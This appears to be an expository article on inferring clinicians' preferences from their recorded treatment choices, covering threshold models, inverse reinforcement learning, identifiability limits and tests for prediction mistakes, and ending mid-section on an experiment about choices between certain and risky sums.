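# Inferring clinicians' preferences from observed medical decisions

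## Medical decisions as evidence of preference

Clinicians often have to weigh one harm against another. A drug that prevents clots can cause bleeding, and an operation that cures some patients can injure others. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have tried to infer how much weight clinicians give each outcome from the choices that hospitals and insurers record. They are looking for a revealed preference, which is a ranking of outcomes or actions inferred from what people choose rather than what they say.

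The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person holds X to be at least as good as Y if they ever pick X from a set of options that also contains Y. Most economists never went as far as Samuelson, and medical decisions illustrate why. Choosing between two sweets requires hardly any beliefs about the consequences, but a doctor choosing between two drugs usually has no liking for either. The doctor wants the patient to recover and has a belief, possibly a wrong one, about which drug will achieve that, and the prescription depends on both.

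Some economists expect observed choices to reveal little about preferences, even setting aside uncertainty about what the decision-maker believed. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, point out that a choice shows only that the person liked the chosen option at least as much as the others available. They prefer surveys that ask people to make hypothetical choices. They write about how the public values health states, but the point also applies to doctors.

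One practical reason to try anyway is that doctors treat similar patients very differently. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) reports that differences in how intensively the average physician treats patients explain roughly a third of the regional variation in older Americans' use of health care. The review also reports that a doctor typically writes two-thirds of their antipsychotic prescriptions for a single drug, and that the favourite differs from doctor to doctor. A stable difference like this is called a practice style, whatever its cause. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change a practice style, because better information can correct a mistaken belief but won't do much about fees that pay more for a bigger operation, or about a sincere difference in values.

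Auditors can also use the method. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes work that flags a clinician's decisions as suboptimal when they depart from what colleagues in aggregate seem to be aiming at. The paper itself argues for the opposite reading, that a computer can learn from a clinician who overrides its advice. The right reading depends on why the clinician departed from the norm, which can't be determined from the departure alone.

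The newest demand for inferred preferences comes from developers of treatment software. In reinforcement learning, a program learns whichever treatment rule earns the highest total of a numerical score, which someone has to define. Most developers use survival or a few physiological measurements. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that small design choices in a hand-built score can change the recommended treatment. Inferring the score from what clinicians already do looks like a way to avoid this problem.

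### The threshold model

The simplest tool for the inference is a formula for deciding under diagnostic uncertainty, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed in the 1970s. A patient may or may not have a disease, no further test is available, and the clinician must treat or hold off. Let *p* be the probability of disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has it, which is the value of that patient's outcome with treatment minus the value without. Let *H* be the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment brings an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worth giving when

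$$pB \ge (1-p)H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. It falls as the benefit grows relative to the harm, which fits ordinary practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, because it is lethal and needs quick action. They want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

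Pauker and Kassirer meant the formula as advice, but it can also be used in reverse to infer a clinician's preferences from her treatment threshold. Suppose she treats only when she puts the chance of disease at 2% or more. At 2%, treating and not treating are worth the same to her, so 0.02 × *B* = 0.98 × *H*, and *B*/*H* = 49. She acts as if missing the benefit for one sick patient were as bad as needlessly treating 49 healthy ones. A threshold of 10% implies a ratio of 9, and a threshold of 50% implies that she weighs benefit and harm equally. Felder and Mayrhofer (2022), in *Revealed Preference in Medical Decisions*, apply the same reasoning to guidelines. A medical society that recommends a cut-off implies a ratio of benefit to harm, even if it doesn't state one.

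*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested whether doctors behave as if they had a threshold for treating. It presented written cases of lung clots and leukaemia to 41 respondents, nearly all of them practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the threshold model predicts. This was an easy test, since the cases supplied the benefits and harms and even told respondents the probability above which they should treat. A version of the model that mixed calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched the answers better than the plain formula, so a ratio of 49 may partly reflect a doctor's fear of missing the disease.

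The ratio also mixes values with medical facts. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, pull the two apart by writing the threshold as

$$p^{*} = \frac{RV_H \times H_{rx}}{RRR \times M},$$

where *M* is the risk of a bad outcome from the untreated disease, *RRR* is the share of that risk which treatment removes, *H*<sub>rx</sub> is the risk of harm from the treatment, and *RV*<sub>H</sub> is how bad the decision-maker thinks that harm is compared with the disease outcome. Take a treatment that halves a 20% risk and causes a serious bleed in 1% of patients. Someone who minds the bleed exactly as much as the disease outcome should treat from 0.01/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10%. Now a clinician turns up who treats from 2%. She may think a bleed only a fifth as bad. Or she may mind it just as much and believe that bleeds happen to 1 patient in 500. Her threshold is the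 same either way, and only the first is a difference in preference.

The probability in the formula also depends on belief, because it is the clinician's own estimate. The observer usually has to substitute a risk calculated from the records. If the patients at her cut-off have a calculated risk of 2% but she believes it is 10%, her ratio is 9, and the observer's figure of 49 is too high by a factor of more than five.

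Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease when a test is available. Below the lower one, the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the clinician should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. Both cut-offs depend partly on the test's reliability and risks, so a clinician may order many scans because they fear missing the disease or because their scanner is good.

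### Decisions over time

Most hospital care involves a series of choices among several options. For example, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might lower a 58-year-old woman's mean arterial pressure to 57 mm Hg. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels) if the pressure stays low, with an initial target of 65 mm Hg. If she is still at 57 after the fluid, the doctor can start the vasopressor, give more fluid, do both, or wait, and that decision will change the options four hours later.

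This is usually written as a Markov decision process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) translates its parts into clinical terms, with the clinician as the decision-maker. The state is the patient's condition, including her blood pressure, laboratory results and age. The action is the treatment. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, so it represents her physiology. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, for example a large positive number for survival, a small positive number for a pressure above 65 and a negative number for an irregular heartbeat caused by the drug. A policy gives the probability of each treatment in each state.

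"Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. This is a demanding assumption for hospital records. If a doctor notices that a patient's skin is mottled and nobody charts it, the state in the record is wrong.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The total value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

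$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where *V*(*s*′) is the value of being in the next state and following the policy from there. Researchers normally choose γ themselves, and the choice is not innocent. With four-hour steps, ten days is 60 steps. At γ = 0.99 survival on day ten still counts for 55% of its face value, and at γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.2%. A researcher who assumes the second figure will have to explain the doctor's efforts by something that happens sooner, such as the blood pressure.

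Real clinicians don't always pick the best action, even by their own lights. To allow for that, modellers often assume a "softmax" rule, under which better actions are chosen more often but not every time:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here β sets how strongly the doctor's choices depend on value. If the only options are the vasopressor and more fluid, and the vasopressor is worth one point more, the doctor starts the vasopressor 73% of the time with β = 1, 95% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation. The researcher sees that 73% of patients in this state got the vasopressor, and estimates a reward function under which that policy would be optimal or nearly so.

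Tan and colleagues divide the records of 25,370 intensive-care stays into four-hour steps, describe each patient by 48 variables, and sort the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. Their method learns from comparisons between whole courses of care, using a two-option softmax, partly because they doubt the assumption in classical inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that observed behavior is close to optimal. Clinicians vary in expertise, hospitals impose protocols, and observed care is often not close to optimal. The softmax rule allows for random errors, but not for an error that everyone on the ward makes in the same direction. A model that doesn't account for such shared errors separately will attribute them to the clinicians' preferences.

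### What else a choice can express

For the earlier patient at 57 mm Hg, one doctor might start the vasopressor at once while another waits four hours. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding such situations, where clinicians respond to low blood pressure very differently, though these differences are harder to explain than to find.

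The second doctor may have a different preference. Unlike her colleague, she may accept a few more hours of low blood pressure to spare the patient the risk of an irregular heartbeat.

Or she may hold a different belief about the patient's condition or what a treatment will do. Perhaps she thinks another litre of fluid will raise the patient's blood pressure. Such beliefs can be badly wrong for a long time. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, as Currie and colleagues recall. An observer who assumed this practice was near-optimal would have to conclude that the doctors valued blood loss, though they presumably wanted what doctors want now.

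Skill is the ability to judge a case correctly or to carry out a treatment well. Vasopressors are often given through a central line, a catheter placed in a large vein, so a doctor who is slow at placing one has a reason to delay the drug, although the sepsis guideline suggests starting it through an ordinary vein in the arm instead of waiting. Diagnostic skill can also shift a doctor's threshold, even when the doctor's values stay the same.

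Habit is repeating a choice because one made it before, when the case itself would not lead to it. If the doctor is holding off out of habit, she does so because she always gives one more bag of fluid first, and she has not asked whether this patient needs it. A doctor might also prescribe the favourite antipsychotic out of habit, or equally because it is the drug whose dosing she knows best.

A constraint removes an option, or makes it harder to choose, for reasons other than the clinician's aims. SCCM lists the availability of monitored beds as a consideration before restricting fluids, because a restrictive approach may make a vasopressor necessary. A doctor who gives fluid because no monitored bed is free will appear, from her record for that night, to prefer fluid.

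### Whose preference

Even when a decision reflects a real preference, that preference may not be the clinician's. If a patient refuses a breathing tube, or a family asks for everything possible, the choice will appear in the data as something the doctor did or didn't do. In the formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues, the decision-maker can be the physician or the patient, and the weight on harm is that of whoever decides. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) builds the patient's welfare into the threshold and lets the threshold vary with the patient's characteristics. On that view, a good doctor would have different thresholds for different kinds of patients, and their average would not describe how she decides for any of them.

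Hospitals and payers also have aims. Currie and colleagues model a doctor's utility as the medical benefit to the patient plus a term for the doctor's pay and costs. The second term can be negative when a hospital or insurer sets its rewards to discourage a procedure. They cite evidence that the same doctors' leanings affected care less among privately insured patients than in Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65, perhaps because prices vary more between private plans.

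Some models represent the doctor's and patient's preferences separately. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes simulations in which a doctor and a patient, each with their own weights on cost, efficacy and side effects, negotiate a treatment. The simulations need these weights as input, either from a survey or by assumption. IRL on hospital records normally returns one reward function for everyone who influenced the decision, and it is the researcher who labels that function the clinician's.

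### The records

Much of the intensive-care work uses the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC), a family of databases drawn from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) describes more than forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents its larger successor, which covers 364,627 patients and 94,458 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2022 and includes vital signs, laboratory results, infusions, orders and bills. Research using these databases has long been limited to practice at one American teaching hospital, though PhysioNet's *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (2026) now offers hospital and intensive-care records from Brazil.

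Two features of MIMIC-IV make clinicians' preferences harder to infer. First, to protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a separate random amount. This preserves the intervals within a patient's stay but hides which patients were on the unit together, so researchers cannot tell when a full ward, a very common constraint, limited a clinician's choices. Second, the caregiver code attached to an intensive-care event identifies the person who documented it, who may not have made the decision. Some hospital-wide tables do identify who ordered a drug or test, but for bedside treatment, a researcher trying to compare individual doctors may end up comparing the people who recorded the care.

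Averaging the blood pressure and adding up the drug doses within each four-hour step also makes it unclear whether the pressure fell before the vasopressor started or rose because of it.

Insurance claims have nearly the opposite strengths. They cover very large populations, follow patients from one provider to the next, and record payments, so they suit questions about money and practice style. But because claims are requests for payment, they list diagnosis and procedure codes and generally omit blood pressure, scan results, and treatments the patient declined. Doctors therefore knew about differences in severity between patients that are missing from the claims, where two patients with the same code can look alike even if one is much more ill.

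Treatment plans, especially in radiotherapy, come closest to a written statement of a trade-off. A radiotherapy plan specifies the dose to the tumour and to each nearby organ, so it records the compromise in numbers, with little of the uncertainty about the timing of events that affects bedside records. Several people usually shape the plan, including the physicist or dosimetrist who ran the planning software, and the software limits which plans they can produce. Research files often contain only the plan the physician approved, so they do not show whether the physician compared it with alternatives, or what those were.

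## What choices alone can and cannot identify

Better records would remove some of these obstacles. Suppose a hospital charted everything a doctor noticed and treated so many patients that a researcher knew exactly how often she chose each treatment in each state and what happened next. The researcher still could not infer her aims from these records alone. Economists say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of them, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Records of choices alone do not identify a doctor's reward function, so researchers debate which extra assumptions would help and whether those assumptions are credible.

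### Many reward functions fit the same policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found many. One is zero everywhere. It ranks no outcome above any other, so every treatment is equally good and whatever the doctor did was optimal. Doubling every reward in a function, or adding the same number to all of them, also leaves the best treatment unchanged. This rescaling does no harm, because it keeps the doctor's ranking of outcomes.

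The softmax rule rules out a reward of zero for everything, which would make the doctor choose every treatment equally often, but it leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined. A doctor with β = 3 who thinks the vasopressor is one point better than more fluid will start it 95% of the time, and so will a doctor with β = 1 who thinks it is three points better. A mild preference followed consistently therefore produces the same record as a strong preference followed erratically. Researchers usually set β to 1, but then a doctor's larger estimated rewards don't show that she cares more than another doctor.

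Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a less obvious ambiguity, which goes by the name of reward shaping. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each patient state, and add to the reward a payment for moving between states:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The doctor's reward rises by Φ(*s*) when the patient enters state *s* and falls by the same amount when the patient leaves it. Over a whole course of care these changes cancel, except for the first, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on the patient's initial state. The doctor's choices can't affect that state, so the ranking of her options stays the same.

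An example with two states shows how much this can change. A patient's blood pressure is either low or stable. The vasopressor always makes a low pressure stable by the next step, waiting leaves it low, and a stable pressure stays stable. Let γ be 0.9, and let the doctor earn one point for every step that begins with a stable pressure. Being stable is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. From the low state, starting the drug is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step before starting it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Let Φ be 10 for the stable state and 0 for the low one.

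| What happens in one step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stable pressure stays stable | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Vasopressor makes low pressure stable | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Doctor waits, pressure stays low | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, starting the vasopressor is still worth 9 and waiting one step is still worth 8.1, but the doctor now gets nine points for starting the drug and none for a stable patient. The original reward describes a doctor who wants her patients to have a safe blood pressure. Her records would be identical to those of a doctor who enjoys giving the drug, whom the shaped reward could describe.

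On a ward where the drug had stopped working, a doctor who wanted stable patients would have no reason to give it, while a doctor who enjoyed giving it would carry on. The formula assigns the nine points to the recovery, so a doctor with exactly that reward would also have no reason to give it. But where the drug always works, no record can show whether the points belong to the recovery or to giving the drug. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give a reason for recovering the actual reward function: one that merely fits the observed decisions will reproduce them in the original setting but may fail when the setting changes.

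Cao and colleagues also worked out exactly how much stays open under the softmax rule. Take the observed policy π and assign any value *v*(*s*) you like to each patient state. Exactly one reward function fits both:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Choices alone cannot identify every reward because there are more unknown rewards than independent choice frequencies. Suppose a researcher sorts patients into 100 states and treatments into 25 options, the number Tan and colleagues used. The researcher must then find 2,500 rewards, one for each combination of state and treatment. The policy supplies only 24 independent frequencies per state, because the 25 must add up to one. That makes 2,400 in total and leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state. Data from more patients would make the 2,400 frequencies more precise but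 would not determine the other 100. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the choices how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the future it leads to.

When several reward functions fit the same decisions, a researcher who needs one answer has to pick it by some rule. Ng and Russell suggest preferring the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to make an algorithm settle on one answer, but a doctor's actual aims may not be the ones that maximize that margin. The problem also arises outside toy examples, since two very different sets of weights have fitted the same ventilation records.

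Whether an ambiguity in the inferred reward function matters depends on how the function will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares kinds of data by the changes to the reward function that each cannot reveal, and uses by the changes that each can tolerate. Someone who only wants to recommend treatments on the same ward can tolerate shaping, because it doesn't change which treatment is best, but someone who wants to know whether doctors value stable blood pressure can't.

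### The economists' version of the same model

Economists derived the softmax rule differently. In a dynamic discrete choice model, such as John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the decision-maker never errs and always takes the option with the highest total of immediate reward, discounted future value and a random term. The random term represents what she knows about that option but the researcher doesn't. If these terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, and are independent across options and over time, the softmax formula gives the probability of each choice. Maximum-entropy IRL, the most common form of IRL, reaches the same formula by giving the decision-maker a bonus for being unpredictable. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore treat the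 two approaches as one model.

The mathematics is the same in both approaches, but the explanations of doctors' behaviour differ. On the usual IRL reading, a doctor who gives fluid to the 27% of patients for whom the model ranks a vasopressor higher is being inconsistent. On the economists' reading, she had a good reason each time that the chart omits. Choice frequencies can't show which reading is correct. The economists' reading also requires the omitted reasons to be independent from one step to the next, but many clinical reasons persist, such as mottled skin that nobody charts at noon and that will probably still be there at four.

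To get a single reward function out of the model, researchers add a restriction called a normalisation, commonly by fixing the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. Sometimes this is only a convention, but it can also be an assumption about the doctor's values. If the reference action is giving no drug, for example, the researcher assumes that the immediate reward of withholding a drug is the same for a patient in shock as for one who is nearly well.

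Van der Laan and colleagues also show how much the discount factor matters. Their data record the choices of patients, not doctors, over 731 spells of illness (5,356 days) among employed Americans in 1987. Each day, the person chose whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. Working without seeing a doctor was the reference action, with a reward of zero. They estimated the model with three discount factors because the choices do not identify the right one without further assumptions. With daily steps, a reward a week away counts for 48% of its full value at γ = 0.90 and 93% at γ = 0.99.

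| Estimate | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying home, no doctor's visit, at the start of an illness | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.859 |
| Reward for staying home and seeing a doctor, at the start of an illness | −1.562 | −1.087 | −0.403 |
| Change in total value if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days | 0.383 | 0.379 | 0.409 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.90, people seem to strongly dislike a day at home with a doctor's visit. With γ = 0.99, the estimated dislike is three-quarters smaller, and its 95% confidence interval (−1.287 to 0.481) includes zero, so they might not dislike it at all. Both estimates come from the same people and the same choices. Those choices identify only the combined value of today and the discounted future, so when the researcher gives the future more weight, the estimate for today has to change.

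The bottom row hardly changes because it compares two policies, and shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the amount cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. A researcher can therefore sometimes say how much better one policy is than another by the decision-maker's own standards without knowing her reward function. The comparison must use the discount factor and transition probabilities she actually faced, so it can't show how she would judge the same policies with a new drug.

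The positive sign in that row implies that people gain when they lose the option of seeing a doctor early, but someone who always chooses well can't gain by losing an option. The number is positive because the calculation counts only the systematic reward and leaves out the random term. The restriction saves people from pointless visits if the random term represents errors, but hurts them if it represents reasons that the survey missed, such as a frightening symptom. So even the best-identified number in the table has no clear meaning until someone decides how far to trust people's choices.

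### Rationality is also an assumption

So far we have assumed that the doctor pursues her aims well, apart from some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A researcher sees only the resulting policy.

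For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the observed policy no matter what the reward function is. It describes a doctor who acts purely from habit and might want anything or nothing. A reward of 1 for whatever the doctor did and 0 for everything else also always fits, when paired with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair describes a doctor who wants to do exactly what she does. Every pair also has a mirror image that fits equally well. If a doctor's record fits someone who wants her patients to live and decides well, it also fits someone who wants them to die and always chooses against that goal.

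Watching the doctor in more settings doesn't remove these pairs, because the planner can be adjusted to fit whatever she does there too. Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove them either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the silly pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as a pair can be. A realistic description is longer because it has to specify both what the doctor wants and how she falls short of it. Reversing the sign of both halves of a pair adds only a few symbols. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the realistic pair is short, but choosing that language would amount to assuming the answer.

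We know that doctors are not trying and failing to murder their patients, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this knowledge does not come from the record of treatments. They call such outside knowledge normative assumptions. They observe that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions.

Shared assumptions easily rule out the murderous doctor, but they help much less when two well-meaning doctors disagree about a risk. Suppose both doctors treat patients whose true risk is at least 2%. One judges that 2% risk correctly, while her colleague believes it is 10%. As in the earlier example, their ratios of benefit to harm are 49 and 9. In general, a doctor who believes the risk at her cut-off is *b* has a ratio of (1 − *b*)/*b*. A belief of 1% gives 99 and a belief of 50% gives 1, so a researcher can get any ratio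 from the same records by changing the assumed error.

If both doctors learned the true risks, the one whose estimates were already accurate would make the same decisions as before, while her colleague would stop treating patients whose true risk is between 2% and 10%.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, are more hopeful about recovering preferences from people who make mistakes. They begin by arguing that choices alone don't fully reveal preferences even if people are rational. Someone might pick cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice, but be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without asking. No choice she makes could refute this, since the preference applies only when she has no choice. We dismiss it because it is absurd. They argue that if ordinary revealed preference already relies on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm,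 economists may as well use reasonable assumptions about mistakes too.

One proposal is to start from bets. If someone prefers more money to less, and how much she values money doesn't depend on the event, then her bets reveal how probable she thinks the event is. The researcher compares that belief with the true probability. When they differ, the researcher looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to reinterpret other choices. For example, someone who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row may accept worse odds to bet on tails, because she thinks tails is due. If she also asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, the researcher can infer that she prefers blueberries.

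A researcher could tell the two doctors apart with a version of the bet, by offering each a choice between two tickets for a patient at the cut-off. The first ticket gives a 90% chance of a dollar if the patient has the disease. The second gives a 10% chance of a dollar if the patient doesn't. A doctor who believes the risk is 10% is indifferent, because either ticket gives her a 9% chance of winning. A doctor who believes it is 2% will prefer the second ticket, which gives her a 9.8% chance of winning, compared with 1.8% for the first. Hospital records don't contain bets like this. A treatment decision is a sort of wager, but its stakes are *B* and *H*, which the researcher is trying to measure.

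### The same aims in different settings

Better data can resolve some of the ambiguity if the researcher assumes that the doctor is close to optimal. Cao and colleagues prove that choices made under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to a constant, as long as the reward function is the same in both. In the two-state example, if both doctors moved to a ward where the vasopressor works only some of the time, the one who wants stable patients would value it less, while the one who enjoys giving it would not. Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse pairs and trios of environments and find that this harmless constant always remains.

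Two settings with different physiology but the same aims are hard to find. A doctor who moves to another hospital may have sicker patients and better equipment, but her pay, her colleagues and her chance of being sued will probably change too, and all of these can alter what she is trying to achieve. Comparing doctors within one hospital avoids the move, but requires assuming that they share a reward function. That assumption rules out the differences in values that a study of practice style might be designed to detect.

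To use doctors who differ in patience, the researcher must also know how patient each one is, as measured by a discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that if the researcher assigns the wrong discount factors, the true reward function may not be among those that reproduce every expert's policy. The paper also reports that with enough experts, only a small range of discount factors allows any shared reward function to fit, so the data partly identify the discount factors too.

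### Ruling out some motives in advance

A researcher studying a simpler decision, such as whether to order a test, can ask directly whether the doctor's beliefs are wrong, without a full reward function. Rambachan (2022) determined what this requires in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. In one of his examples, emergency doctors decide which patients should have a stress test for a heart attack. The researcher knows each patient's recorded characteristics and whether the doctor ordered the test, but learns whether there was a heart attack only for patients who were tested. The doctor may also know things that the record omits, and Rambachan puts no limit on what those might be.

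A doctor makes a systematic prediction mistake, in the sense used here, if no allowable set of values and no private information could make her choices optimal given accurate beliefs. Without further assumptions, nobody can show that she has made one, because two explanations are always available. She may care differently about different kinds of patient, so that each kind has its own threshold for testing. Or her private information may have told her which untested patients were healthy.

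The researcher therefore has to rule out both excuses. Ruling out the first requires an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some patient characteristics affect the doctor's beliefs about risk but not how much she cares about a correct decision. For instance, age might affect both, while the type of symptom might affect only her beliefs about risk. Ruling out the second requires a limit on how healthy the untested patients could have been. If patients reach doctors more or less at random, colleagues who test more will have tested many patients like the ones this doctor doesn't test, and their results provide such a limit.

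With both in place, accurate beliefs imply an inequality. Written for testing, it is

$$\min_{x_1}\ \mu_1(x_0,x_1)\ \ge\ \max_{x_1}\ \underline{\mu}_0(x_0,x_1).$$

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> stands for the characteristics that may affect the doctor's values, such as age, and *x*<sub>1</sub> for those that affect only risk, such as symptoms. μ<sub>1</sub> is the rate of heart attacks among the patients she tested, and the underlined μ<sub>0</sub> is the lowest rate the limit allows among those she didn't test. So among patients of the same age, every group she tests should have at least as high a rate of heart attacks as every group she leaves untested.

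Suppose that 4% of a doctor's tested patients with chest pain had heart attacks, and that the rate was at least 6% among her untested patients of the same age with breathlessness. She tested some patients whose risk was 4% or lower, so her threshold for testing can't be above 4%. But she didn't test some whose risk was 6% or higher, so it can't be below 6%, and no single threshold fits both choices. Private information can't explain the contradiction, because it can only sort patients within a group and can't change the group's average risk. If the two groups differed in age, however, her threshold could be 4% for the first and 6% for the second, and her choices would be consistent.

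If the numbers were reversed, with at least 6% in every tested group and a lower limit of 4% in the untested ones, her choices would pass. They would also narrow down her values, since any threshold between 4% and 6% would fit, which corresponds to a benefit-to-harm ratio between about 16 and 24. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it requires much weaker assumptions than IRL does.

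Rambachan applies the test to New York City judges who decide which defendants to release before trial and estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes about who will fail to appear in court.

If a doctor's choices fail the test, then her beliefs are inaccurate, the exclusion restriction is false, or both. In medicine, the restriction is often the less plausible assumption. Rambachan notes that researchers studying medical testing usually assume a doctor's payoffs are the same for all patients. But a doctor may reasonably think it worse to miss a heart attack in a 40-year-old parent than in a 90-year-old with advanced dementia, and may weigh the discomfort of a medical test differently for each. He suggests repeating the analysis with different restrictions, to see how freely the doctor's values would have to vary across patients for her choices to be consistent with accurate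 beliefs. He also suggests choosing the restriction on legal or ethical grounds, by assuming that her values don't depend on characteristics that ought not to affect them. A failure would then mean that the doctor either misjudged the risks or cared about something she shouldn't have.

### What close calls reveal

A researcher who assumes that doctors' beliefs are accurate can estimate the threshold itself, and some decisions are far more useful for this than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies this problem as inverse decision theory, which earlier researchers had introduced for doctors who choose treatments from a few test results. The model uses Pauker and Kassirer's threshold in reverse, inferring from a doctor's decisions how the doctor weighs treating a healthy patient against leaving a sick one untreated. The doctor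 treats when the probability of disease is at least *c*, the loss from treating a healthy patient as a share of the combined loss from both errors. When *c* is 0.02, the doctor considers leaving a sick patient untreated 49 times as bad as treating a healthy one.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that uncertainty about the diagnosis makes a doctor's preferences easier to infer. If every patient either certainly has a heart attack or certainly doesn't, every doctor who prefers correct decisions will treat the first kind and send the second home, so her choices don't reveal whether her threshold for treatment is 1% or 99%. Only patients with intermediate probabilities force her to risk one error or the other, and the probability at which she switches from sending patients home to treating them is *c*.

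They also show that the number of decisions a researcher needs grows in proportion to 1/(*p*ε), where ε is the acceptable error in *c* and *p* is the density of patients whose probability of disease is close to the threshold. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many decisions, whereas in statistics it usually takes four times as many. But a hospital where most cases are obvious supplies very few useful decisions, however large its database. Low thresholds also need especially precise estimates, because an estimate of 2%, give or take one percentage point, allows any ratio from 32 to 99.

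Researchers can still recover a doctor's threshold when she makes some kinds of error. For example, she might ignore part of the information, such as one of the test results, and decide as well as she can with the rest. Researchers can then recover her threshold if they know what she ignores or, under a further technical condition, if they know only a set of things she might be ignoring. This covers some differences in skill, which matter because radiologists, for instance, differ in skill as well as in thresholds.

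Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor and the researcher both know the true probabilities. If a doctor mistakes a 2% probability of disease for 10%, and 10% is just enough for her to act, their method would report her threshold as 2%. Uncertain cases alone can't fix this. A doctor who is correctly certain of a diagnosis has no mistaken probability to act on. Mistaken beliefs change her decisions most in close calls, which are also the cases that reveal her values.

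### Looking for the mistaken choices

Another strategy is to identify mistaken choices, discard them, and infer preferences from the rest. This requires a reliable test for mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tried three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, and the tests gave conflicting results.

The 999 people in the main experiment chose between options such as $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. The certain sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the certain sum half the time. When one option was certain, people took it 74% of the time. This might reflect a real preference for safety or a mistake.

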